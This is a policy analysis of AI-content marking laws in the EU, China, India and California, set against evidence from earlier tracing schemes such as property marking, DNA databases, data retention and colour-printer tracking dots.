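# What Past Traceability Mandates Show About Tracing AI-Generated Content

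## What a traceability mandate is, and what AI laws now require

A traceability mandate is a legal or officially arranged requirement that a product, message or user be linkable to a source. Governments have applied such requirements to printed pages, explosives, mobile phone numbers, online comments and telephone calls, mostly so that investigators can trace a harmful item to whoever made or sent it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, China, India, the European Union and California brought into force rules that extend the idea to artificial intelligence by requiring companies to mark any pictures, sound or video their AI systems generate. The EU and Chinese rules also cover text. The rules differ a good deal in what the marks identify.

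Take a realistic nude picture of a woman who never posed for it, posted on a social network by an account with an invented name. Apps that make such pictures from an ordinary photograph spread so widely that the EU wrote a prohibition on them into its AI Act in July 2026, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Starting from the picture alone, a trace might answer four questions:

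1. Did an AI system make it?
2. Which company's system made it?
3. Which account on that system asked for it?
4. Which person was using the account?

Attribution means tying an item to a source, and each question concerns a different source: an AI system of any kind, a provider (the company behind the system), an account, or a person. The social network can label the picture "AI-generated" once it knows that some AI system made it. A regulator enforcing the new EU prohibition needs to identify the provider, because the prohibition applies to companies that release a system meant for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider needs to identify the account to close it. A prosecutor, or the woman if she wants to sue, needs to identify a person.

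Each step requires more data than the last. A mark is information placed in or on an item to show its origin. If the mark only has to show that a picture is AI-generated, every such picture could carry the same one. Marks that show the provider must differ between companies, and could be a name, a code, or a hidden pattern that only one company's detector recognises. Neither kind of mark involves information about users.

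To trace a picture to an account, a company could write the account number into the picture, but it is neater to give each picture its own serial number and record which account received it. That record is part of a provider log, which is an AI company's own record of accounts, requests and outputs. A company that stores copies or compact digital summaries of its outputs can also match a picture against them without a serial number. The log has to cover every picture, because nobody knows in advance which one will cause harm.

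Tracing an account to a person requires a register, meaning records that connect a mark, number or account to a person or company. A checked identity document makes for a stronger register than an email address typed at sign-up. Even a good register gives only the name of whoever opened the account, and someone else may have typed the request.

A serial number is therefore meaningless to anyone who lacks the matching log, and a file that contains no personal data can still be traced to a named user if the right records exist. Anyone judging a marking law has to consider both what the file must contain and what records must be kept.

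| | In force | AI origin | Provider | Account | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026 (older systems: 2 December) | Yes | Mainly through each company's detector | Optional logs of outputs | No, apart from guidance on AI agents |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes, visible and hidden | Yes, in the file | Item number in the file; logs in some cases | Through separate identity rules |
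| India | 20 February 2026 | Yes, except text | Yes, where feasible | No new logging duty | Possible disclosure to a victim |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Yes, except text | Yes, where feasible | Item number, no logging duty | Detectors must withhold it |

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that audio, image, video and text outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". This wording only requires the mark to show that content came from AI, so an identical mark used by every company would satisfy it.

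The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) attributes the extra four months to the Digital Omnibus. Both old and new systems now fall under the duty. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Source code, very short strings, output read only by machines, and AI help with standard editing are exempt. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

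The provider had to mark the woman's picture, but the Act may not have required the person who made and posted it to label it. Businesses and other professional users must label deepfakes visibly, but the Act's duties on users exclude purely personal activity. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes privately and spreads them on social media. If the person who made the woman's picture was acting privately, any case against them would rest on other law, such as criminal law.

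The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out in detail how to mark content. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate for showing compliance, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them to the part for providers, according to the Commission's signatory list (European Commission, 2026). Those 103 include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, which both run popular image generators, do not appear on the list.

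For most files, the Code requires two layers of marking. The first is metadata, descriptive information stored with the file, which the provider must sign digitally so that later tampering shows. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, observes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits this description. C2PA is the industry standard behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. The second layer is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself that a matching detector can find. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. Most scam messages and abusive comments are shorter than that.

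The signed metadata must record only whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a time stamp if the system has a clock. Everything else is "encouraged", which the Code defines as purely voluntary. The Code encourages signatories to add the names of the AI system and the company, and to leave out "privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". The binding limit on personal data in the mark therefore comes from general EU data protection law. A user's own name may be included at their request, preferably in a separate compartment. The privacy wording is new since the second draft, which WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, had criticized for having none on signed metadata.

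A company can comply without writing its name in the file, but the Code still provides a way to identify it. Every signatory must offer a free detection service that lets people check whether content came from that company's system, so a positive result identifies the provider. Police, regulators, journalists and researchers may use the service without limit. But someone holding the woman's picture may have to try one company's detector after another. This should become easier by 2 February 2027, which Wilson Sonsini's summary gives as the deadline for signatories to have a way to make their detectors work together, such as a common access method or a shared detector.

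The Code provides for tracing content only as far as the provider. Signatories "may" keep logs or fingerprints of their systems' outputs, but only to check whether an item came from their system. Users must have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps it. The Code also disclaims any general commitment to log or retain prompts. Companies may still keep account records for billing or security, as most online services do. Whether anyone in the EU can trace the picture to an account therefore depends on what the provider kept for its own reasons. The prohibition on intimate fakes creates some pressure toward more tracing. Its recitals suggest that providers running a system through their own website might adopt "following and reporting methods for misuse cases", within privacy law, as one safeguard among several.

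AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are the exception. According to the summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 call for agents to disclose that they are artificial and "the identity of the person on whose behalf they are acting". Agents are to repeat the disclosure at key steps such as authorisation and at every new interaction. This identifies the person (or company, since the law counts companies as persons) directly, without going through the provider or an account. But the disclosure covers live dealings with an agent, so it adds no information to a picture found online.

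### China

China's rules came earlier and require more information in the file. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that enforcement started that day, with DeepSeek, Douyin and other large companies already labelling. The Measures build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, which first divided labels into visible and hidden ones, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

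Visible labels are for viewers: a caption in the corner of a picture, a spoken notice or a short rhythm in Morse code for "AI" in a sound file. The hidden label is what matters for tracing. It must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, fixes the exact format, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full. The file's metadata carries a field called "AIGC" with these entries:

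- a value of 1, 2 or 3, for content that is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated;
- the name or code of the company that generated it;
- a unique number that this company assigned to the item;
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it;
- a unique number that the platform assigned.

Two further entries are for security data. Watermarks are optional.

Suppose the picture of the woman came from a Chinese image generator and was posted on a Chinese social network. The generator's company writes its code and an item number into the file. On upload, the network has to check the metadata, show viewers a notice that the picture is AI-generated, and add its own code and number. Anyone who obtains the file then has two item numbers, one from the generator's company and one from the network. If both companies kept records matching these numbers to accounts, the numbers lead to the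 account that made the picture and the account that posted it, which may belong to different people.

The Measures themselves require providers to keep logs in one situation. A provider may supply output without the visible label at a user's request if its service agreement makes clear that the labelling duty passes to the user. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance advice site, lists six months' retention for all labelled content, but Article 9 requires it only for output supplied without the visible label. The state probably wants a record of who requested this output because it carries no visible warning for the public.

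China's requirement to verify users' identities comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, an older regulation that Tech Jacks Solutions describes as covering the whole operation of such services. The labelling rules deal with the marks. No single Chinese text covers every step from picture to person. The item number required by one rule leads to logs, kept under another clause or through the company's own practice, and the logs lead to an account whose holder had to prove their identity. Of the four regimes, only China's has official rules that contribute to every step. Under the Measures, the police (public security departments) are also among the bodies that deal with violations, and providers are to share label information to combat crime.

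### India

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after publication. The rules apply to "intermediaries", a legal term for companies that carry other people's content, including those that offer tools for generating it. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, corrected the names of statutes.

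The amendment covers sound and images that look authentic and depict a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for real. It does not cover text on its own, as Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* notes. Companies must label the covered material prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, "including a unique identifier". Under the rules, the identifier serves "to identify the computer resource of the intermediary" that someone used to make the item, so it points to a company's system and does not have to include a user or account. The October 2025 draft from MeitY (2025) would have required the label, metadata or identifier to be visible or audible. The final version requires this only of the label, so the identifier can stay hidden in the file.

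For unlawful material, companies must instead take technical measures to stop users from making it. Non-consensual intimate images are first on the list of such material. Companies must also warn users of the possible consequences of making it, including "disclosure of the identity of the violating user to the complainant", where the complainant is a victim or someone acting for one. No other regime covered here has a similar provision. The clause mentions neither a court nor the police, only disclosure "in accordance with applicable law".

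The amendment does not clearly require a company to give a victim the user's name. Disclosure first appears in a warning to users about what "may" happen. A separate clause requires a company that learns of a violation to take "expeditious and appropriate action", including the steps in the warning. Read literally, however, that clause covers synthetic material that would be lawful if labelled, while the warning covers material that is unlawful in itself. The drafters may well have meant the duty to cover both. The safer reading is that a company can identify a user to a victim when some other law allows it, and that the amendment leaves unclear when it must. The amendment also does not require companies to verify their users' identities, so the name a victim receives could be false.

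A less conspicuous clause, which could matter as much, extends references to unlawful "information" in the older rules to synthetic material and specifically mentions rule 4(2). That rule requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message in India when a court or the government orders it. An AI-made picture forwarded through a chat app could in principle be traced to whoever first sent it there, even if the file carries no mark.

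### California

California's governor signed the *California AI Transparency Act* on 19 September 2024, with a start date of 1 January 2026. AB 853, an amendment signed on 13 October 2025, delayed this to 2 August 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The Act, now in effect, applies to companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. A company that offers a text generator can meet that definition, but the duties cover only images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

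The Act requires each covered company to place a hidden disclosure in the content its system generates. Where feasible, the disclosure must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This makes the content traceable directly to the provider, as under China's rules. The company must also offer users the option of a visible label and give the public a free tool that checks whether its system made or altered a given file.

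The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* is unusual because its definitions separate tracing content to a provider from tracing it to a user. "System provenance data" is information about an item's authenticity, or about the type of device or service that made it, that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" is personal information, or device and service details that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. Under the Act, the detection tool must report any system data it finds in a file and must not output any personal data. The EU's Code recommends, but does not require, keeping private details out of the metadata.

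AB 853 also applies to other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show it to users, and sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that don't make the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must include an option to mark authentic recordings, and embed such marks by default. The California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) sets civil penalties of $5,000 per violation. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025), written a month before the governor signed the bill, gave it full marks for privacy because it prohibits the retention of personal provenance data.

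That prohibition covers only data that travels in files. The Act neither requires nor forbids a company to keep ordinary records of who used its generator. If the woman in the picture ran the file through the right company's tool, she would learn which system made it and when. To find the account used to make it, she would have to go to court for the company's records, which it may not have kept.

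## How to measure whether a tracing scheme works

For a trace to lead from the woman's picture to whoever made it, five things have to happen. The app has to put a mark in the picture. The mark has to survive whatever people do to the file afterwards, such as cropping it or taking a screenshot. Someone has to run the right detector and read the mark. The reading has to lead to an account, through a provider log or another register. Finally, the account details have to name the person who typed the request. One failure anywhere ends the trace, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

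P(correct trace) = P(M) × P(S | M) × P(R | M, S) × P(A | M, S, R) × P(N | M, S, R, A)

M means that the item carried a mark, S that the mark survived, R that someone read it, A that the reading led to an account (or, for a physical object, an owner), and N that the record named the right person. The bar means "given that". P(M) is the scheme's coverage, the share of relevant items that receive a mark. P(S | M) is its survival rate, the share of marked items whose mark is still readable when someone needs it.

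### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. They cover 1,000 harmful items, some made by people who try to avoid being traced, and 1,000 items made by ordinary users who don't.

| Stage | Harmful: pass rate | Harmful: items left | Ordinary: pass rate | Ordinary: items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a mark | 70% | 700 | 90% | 900 |
| Mark survives | 50% | 350 | 90% | 810 |
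| Someone detects it | 60% | 210 | 60% | 486 |
| Leads to an account | 80% | 168 | 95% | 462 |
| Account names the real person | 50% | 84 | 95% | 439 |

The scheme correctly names the user behind only 84 of the 1,000 harmful items, although none of the individual rates looks hopeless. It can correctly name ordinary users about five times as often. The gap comes from people evading the trace by using unmarked tools, registering falsely, using another person's identity or losing the mark.

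Better detectors would not close the gap. If detection rose from 60% to 90% for both groups, the totals would rise to 126 and 658, but their ratio would stay the same. Survival and the accuracy of names matter most. If harmful items matched ordinary ones on just those two rates, the total for harmful items would rise from 84 to 287. That would require marks that are much harder to remove and identity checks that are much harder to cheat, and those checks would involve collecting more data about everybody. A company could also narrow the gap by keeping fewer records on ordinary users, but this would catch no additional offenders.

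The last row obscures a second problem. Of the 168 harmful items that lead to an account, half lead to one that does not name the real person. Some of those accounts will have no usable name. Others will name the victim of a stolen account or identity. This is false attribution, meaning that the trace points to the wrong source. So a register can be 95% accurate for ordinary users and still be wrong half the time in the cases police care about.

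Each rate therefore has to come from harmful items that passed the earlier stages, rather than from whatever figures are available. A company might test survival on ordinary pictures, and a ministry might publish the share of all customers with verified identities, but multiplying those figures gives something like the ordinary column.

An evaluation also can't assume that the stages are independent, even among offenders. Suppose half of offenders are careless and half are careful. Marks survive on 90% of the careless group's items and 10% of the careful group's, and 90% of the careless group and 10% of the careful group register under their real names. On average, 50% of marks survive and 50% of names are real, so if the stages were independent, 25% of items would pass both. The true figure is 41%, and almost all of those items come from the careless group, which tends to pass both stages.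 Success at one stage can also make failure at the other more likely. If marks become hard to remove, a determined person has more reason to put the effort into a false account instead.

Researchers have rarely measured a whole chain, but *Operation Identification* (Knutsson, 1984) came close for a voluntary scheme in which householders marked their valuables with a personal identity number and put up a sign to warn burglars. In 1977, victims of 6,044 burglaries in Stockholm reported about 128,000 stolen objects. Only 5,913 of these entered the police register of stolen property, since most owners had no serial number or other identifying detail to give. Police returned 198. Of the 158 registered objects that carried a personal identity number, they returned four (2.5%). The scheme had low coverage, since only 2–3% of homes had joined, but it also failed at the later stages, since police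 rarely returned even the marked objects in the register.

### Traces, suspects, convictions and crime rates

Advocates of tracing often cite one kind of success as proof of another. A completed trace produces a name, which isn't enough to identify a suspect because someone else may have used the account. Investigators also find many suspects without a trace. Convicting a suspect then requires a prosecutor willing to bring the case and evidence that satisfies a court.

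DNA evidence shows how many cases can be lost between these stages. The DNA is a mark that offenders leave by accident, and police databases are the register. *The DNA field experiment* (Roman, Reid and colleagues, 2009) describes a New York pilot in which biological evidence from 201 burglary scenes yielded 86 usable profiles and 31 database matches. It also cites a British estimate that about half of the detections made through the DNA database led to a conviction, and a quarter of those convictions led to custody. At those rates, about 12 or 13 of every 100 detections led to custody.

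Crime can fall even when no traces are completed. After a property-marking campaign in three Welsh villages in 1983, burglaries in participating homes fell from 128 to 74 in a year. There was no evidence that police recovered any marked items stolen from those homes. The campaign's warning stickers probably reduced burglary more than the marks did.

A tracing scheme that deters people well may complete fewer traces because there are fewer crimes to trace, so deterrence and detection need separate measurements. R Street Institute's *Solving Property Crime Starts at the Scene* summarises research which found that adding offenders to a DNA database cut their reoffending by up to 42% in the first year and made police more likely to catch those who did reoffend.

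### Whether police would have solved the case anyway

A correct trace adds nothing if investigators would have made the same link without it. Knutsson points out that police usually solved burglaries by catching the burglar more or less in the act, when the victim could identify the goods without any number marked on them. The number could matter only when police found suspicious goods that they couldn't connect to a particular burglary.

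The best way to measure whether a tracing scheme works is to withhold the trace in randomly chosen cases. Roman and colleagues did this with biological evidence from up to 500 crime scenes, mostly burglaries, in five US communities. Laboratories tested the DNA in half of the cases and left the other half for at least 60 days while police investigated as usual. Police identified a suspect in 31% of the tested cases and 13% of the others, and made arrests in 22% and 10%. DNA testing therefore raised the rate of suspect identification by 18 percentage points and the arrest rate by 12. Crediting DNA with every suspect in the tested group would overstate its contribution by more than two thirds. Each additional arrest cost slightly more than $14,000.

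When a trial isn't possible, an auditor can at least check whether investigators already had the information that tracing gave them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for a National Security Agency programme that analysed telephone records. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA*, reports that only two of the 15 intelligence reports citing those records gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After receiving one of those two, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. Counting all 15 reports would have greatly overstated the programme's usefulness.

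### Displacement

Displacement means that offenders respond to a measure by changing their target, place or method instead of stopping. Knutsson calculated its possible effect for a case in which 25% of houses display the sign, burglars want to commit 300 burglaries, and every burglar respects the sign. If burglars give up after reaching one marked house, burglaries fall by 25%. If they try a second house before giving up, the fall is 5.7%, and if they try a third, 1.3%. The marked houses are safer in every case, but when burglars try again, most of the burglaries prevented there move to unmarked houses.

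In practice, offenders switch less than this model suggests. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Displacement occurred in 26% of 574 observations, according to the abstract of the 2017 reprint, and when it did occur it was usually smaller than the gain. Nearby places that a measure did not cover sometimes became safer too. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of measures in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

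Carrying this reassurance over to AI would be risky. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets and travel further, but someone who wants a fake nude picture can try another app in a few minutes. Knutsson's persistent burglar may therefore be the better model. High coverage helps less than it seems to if people who want to avoid a trace can easily find tools that don't mark anything.

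### What different kinds of study can show

A before-and-after comparison shows whether something changed, but not why. In the Stockholm suburb that Knutsson studied, burglaries rose from 305 in the four years before the marking campaign to 318 in the four years after, while they fell by 10% in the rest of the police district. Knutsson thinks a couple of very active burglars caused the rise. He got a better answer by comparing houses within the suburb. Burglars hit 7.9% of those with the sign and 8.3% of those without it, a difference well within chance. The two groups had similar burglary rates before the campaign, which makes the comparison fairer.

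National crime statistics are even harder to interpret. Data retention laws require phone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, and when, in case police need them. *General data retention effects on crime* (2020), a compilation from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), found no direct correlation between having such a law and national crime figures. It also warned that the figures were unsuitable for comparing countries, so the finding is weak evidence for or against an effect on crime.

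A comparison-group study estimates what would have happened without the law by looking at similar places that didn't have it. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) uses differences in when European countries introduced and repealed data retention. Across 147 regions in 12 countries, property crime was about 8% lower two years after introduction than in regions still without a law. It rose by a similar amount after repeal. This reversal is the study's most persuasive evidence because few rival explanations would account for both changes.

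The standard statistical method gave the opposite result, a rise in crime after the laws were introduced. When places adopt a law at different times, that method can give some of the law's effects negative weight, and here nearly half of the weights were negative. Maennig and Wilhelm had good grounds for preferring a newer method, but a finding that changes sign with the method needs to be replicated. They also calculated their margins of error by region, although the laws changed country by country. Twelve countries provide much less independent evidence than 147 regions, so the estimate is probably less certain than it looks. And they didn't have enough data to study cybercrime, which is closer to AI misuse than burglary is.

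A later version of the study, covering eleven countries, again found a 7–8% fall in crime, according to the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026). The share of crimes that police solved rose only slightly. Maennig concludes that most of the effect was deterrence and says it may fade as offenders adapt. If he is right, data retention reduced crime without helping police solve much more of it, so solved cases would be the wrong evidence to cite in defense of the law.

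Random assignment, as in the DNA trial, is the strongest design because chance alone decides which cases get the trace. Governments can rarely randomise a national law, but they can introduce it in some regions before others, or record what happens to a random sample of trace requests.

### When the evidence is missing

Individual success stories don't show whether a scheme works. Knutsson calls relying on them "exampling" and accepts it only as illustration, since almost any scheme will have solved a case somewhere. A lack of good studies doesn't show that a scheme is useless either, because often nobody has evaluated it. Heller, Stenzel and colleagues (1975), who assessed property marking across the United States, report that projects had gone unevaluated because staff saw no need or lacked trained people, money or data. Poor records remain a problem, and the Max Planck Society's *What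 is the current state of Germany's security laws?* calls for substantial improvements in how German authorities document their surveillance. No later study can determine whether a trace produced a new lead if police never recorded whether it did.

Other studies look for an effect but are too small to detect one reliably. In Knutsson's study, police solved 9% of the burglaries at participating houses and 8% of those at other houses. There were only about 60 burglaries at participating houses, so even doubling the rate would have meant about five more solved cases, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

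His result on burglary risk deserves more weight because it drew on some 3,500 houses over four years, and the same data showed a benefit from burglar alarms. Burglars hit only 2.6% of the houses that displayed an alarm sign alone. The study would probably have detected a similar effect from marking, though it could have missed a small one.

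## Marking every page: tracking dots in colour printers

Most colour laser printers and copiers cover each page with a pattern of yellow dots that shows which machine printed it and, on many models, when. The dots are less than a millimetre across and almost invisible on white paper. Manufacturers began adding them in Japan in the mid-1980s to help trace counterfeit banknotes, and few owners knew about them before 2004. This is the older tracing scheme most like AI marking, because the machine marks everybody's output automatically and the mark can be linked to a person only through separate records.

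### Reading the dots

The best understood pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor printers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, worked it out in 2005 from pages that supporters sent in and others that its researchers printed at copy shops. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the printer lays down a grid of positions, 15 wide and 8 high, and repeats it over the whole page. Each position either has a dot or doesn't. This is a real grid, which EFF copied from a page printed on a DocuColor 12 in San Francisco:

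| Row | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 | C10 | C11 | C12 | C13 | C14 | C15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| 64 | ● | | | | | | | | | ● | | | | | ● |
| 32 | ● | ● | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | | | ● |
| 16 | ● | ● | | | | ● | | | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | |
| 8 | | | | | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● | | | ● |
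| 4 | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 | | ● | | | | | ● | | | ● | | | | | |
| 1 | ● | | | | | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | |
| **Value** | check | 50 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 127 | 57 | 28 | 5 | 21 | 108 |

Each column after the first is a number in binary. The top position is used only to check for errors. The seven below it are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the positions with dots. Column 6 has dots at 16, 4 and 1, so its value is 21.

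In EFF's key, column 2 gives the minute (50), column 5 the hour (12), column 6 the day (21), column 7 the month (6) and column 8 the last two digits of the year (05). The machine therefore printed this page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. Columns 11 to 14 hold the printer's serial number, two digits per column. Read from right to left, they give 21052857. Column 10 is a separator, columns 3, 4 and 9 are unused, and EFF never established what column 15 means.

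The checks use parity. Every column, and every row except the top one, must contain an odd number of dots. Where a count would be even, the printer adds a dot in the top row or the first column. The hour in column 5 uses two dots (8 and 4), so the printer adds a third at the top. The day in column 6 already uses three, so its top position stays empty.

Suppose a smudge hides the dot worth 4 in column 6. The day now reads 17, a plausible date. But column 6 has only two dots left and the row for 4 has eight instead of nine. Both counts are now even, so both fail the check. The column and row cross at the missing dot, so the reader can restore it. If the smudge hides the dots worth 16 and 4, column 6 has an odd count again and passes. Two rows now fail, which reveals an error without showing which column it is in. The reader would then look at another copy of the grid.

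Parity checks detect misreadings but not forgeries. The grid contains no digital signature, so a pattern copied from another machine's output would pass every check and identify the wrong printer.

Even a genuine serial number is of little use without a record of who owns the printer. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* (van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel) describes the usual procedure, in which a licensed laboratory extracts the code and sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then searches its database for the printer's owner. Distributors may also have recorded the buyer. For the sample page, those records would lead to a branch of FedEx Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, where any customer might have used the machine. The time of printing could then be more useful than the serial number, because police could compare it with receipts or camera footage.

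### An arrangement without a law

In Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017), Peter Crean, a retired Xerox researcher, described how the dots originated. Fuji-Xerox, a joint venture that made most of Xerox's machines, introduced them during a wave of counterfeiting in Japan. "They put it on early and we went along with it," Crean said. Other manufacturers followed with their own patterns.

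EFF sent freedom of information requests to ten US agencies. In December 2008 one of them, the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released documents describing Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2). The central banks of the G-10 countries set up this group in January 1993, together with European banknote printers and Australia, to reduce counterfeiting on colour copiers. SSG-2 negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members made all of the world's colour copiers at the time.

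The group's chairman, Armand (1995), described three systems in a letter to Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Two would let a copier recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. The third, which was "already operational", could trace a counterfeit to the copier that made it. According to the attached summary, the JBMA developed the tracing system "voluntarily".

According to the same summary, legislation might be needed to stop imports of colour copiers without "adequate anti-counterfeiting systems", and the central banks were setting up a group of experts to study the legal issues. This threat mainly concerned the recognition systems, since the manufacturers were resisting one of them and had already installed tracing. It still shows how much exporters stood to lose by refusing the central banks. Crean told Quartz that some countries would have refused to import the printers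 without some assurance that they could track down owners who counterfeited money, and that the US might have tried to block Xerox's machines.

Manufacturers were therefore compelled in effect, but not by law. Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper* that Japan's government was the first to require the codes, but names no statute, and the central banks call the system voluntary in their own papers. Frattini (2008), the EU's justice commissioner, said in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* that he knew of no specific national or EU law on the subject. A paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) likewise found no law that required the marks or prevented manufacturers from dropping them.

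The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) sent the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, the JBMA's draft rules for distributing its decoding software, Bitmap. Under the draft, only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could request the software. The JBMA would check each request through the SSG-2 secretary or the country's embassy in Japan, then supply one master set for 500,000 yen. A named custodian would have to record every copy passed on within the country and promise that nobody else would ask about the details.

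According to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based largely on the released documents, the software apparently identified only the manufacturer. Police then asked that company's contact person about the particular machine, and some companies were slow to answer. Minutes from the Bank for International Settlements (1998) record that delegates from 21 countries, meeting in Stockholm, were reminded to report any trouble getting information from a manufacturer.

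The draft rules strictly limited who could hold the software but were much looser about how holders could use it. They stated that its purpose was to support criminal investigations into counterfeit copies, but they didn't require a court order, an independent check on which pages police traced, or a count of the results.

### Secrecy, and how it ended

Secrecy had a practical purpose. Armand's summary warned that counterfeiters might get around one of the recognition systems if its function became public, and the same reasoning applies to a tracing code. Secrecy was also normal for related anti-counterfeiting measures. The Federal Reserve's Foster (2004) wrote in a draft press statement that inkjet manufacturers had agreed not to release details of their measures against copying banknotes. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks'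 group had asked the software company Adobe not to publicise a similar feature.

Manufacturers mostly avoided telling customers about the dots, rather than denying that they existed. Crean said that Xerox told its salespeople not to raise the subject, but to confirm the feature if a customer asked. Forensic specialists could already read about the codes. A 2001 article by Janis Tweedy in a journal for document examiners sorted them into 13 classes, and Van Beusekom and colleagues built on that work. Crean had also mentioned the codes in public a few times, which drew little reaction.

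The wider public learned of the dots in October 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using printer codes to investigate a gang that forged train tickets. A month later, the magazine *PC World* published an article based on an interview with Crean. Xerox's publicity staff had arranged the interview to promote the company's technology and seem to have been unprepared for the uproar. The Secret Service acknowledged a deal with some manufacturers but had not revealed what information the dots contained, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. EFF worked this out for the DocuColor in 2005.

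The secrecy continued after the dots were exposed. Seth Schoen, who led EFF's research, told Quartz that some manufacturers had switched to a second generation of codes that EFF had never decoded or found a way to detect. Anzuoni, who runs a small press, later tried public decoding software on pages from two Xerox printers. It found nothing on either, although ultraviolet light showed dots on one.

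Keeping the mark secret helps catch offenders who would otherwise avoid the marked machines. But it also keeps legislators from setting limits and makes it hard for a defendant to challenge a reading that only the manufacturer can reproduce. An account code hidden in an AI watermark would involve the same trade-off. Secrecy also prevents most deterrence, because people can't be deterred by a mark they don't know about. Before 2004, nearly all of the scheme's benefit therefore had to come from completed traces.

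### What the scheme achieved

Nobody appears to have published a count of those traces. The central banks' 1995 summary says that the system "considerably increases the likelihood" of catching counterfeiters, but gives no figures. Two years later, in a proposal to start charging for its decoding software, the JBMA wrote that the software had been "proved" to prevent counterfeiting effectively. It gave no figures for this claim either.

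The Dutch ticket case is the best documented police use of tracking dots. EFF explains that investigators took the serial number from the forged tickets and worked with the manufacturer to find out who had bought the printer. Police could therefore trace a printout as far as a buyer. But the press reports described a continuing investigation, so they don't show whether the buyer was the forger or whether police had other leads to the gang.

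European police valued the system. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, began work on a register of decoded printer information in 2000, then offered decoding and training to national forces. Demand for a service suggests that investigators find it useful, but is weak evidence of how many cases it solves. Europol's public statistics don't settle the matter. Europol (2019) counted 1,053 forensic examinations of forged documents and counterfeit currency, but didn't list those involving printer codes separately.

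In January 2025, collectors found tracking dots with a 2024 printing date on many supposed prototype Pokémon cards from 1995 and 1996, which a grading company had certified as authentic. The date was enough to show that those cards were not printed in the 1990s, and the collectors could read it because EFF and others had made the code public. This success is publicly known because it needed neither police nor a register.

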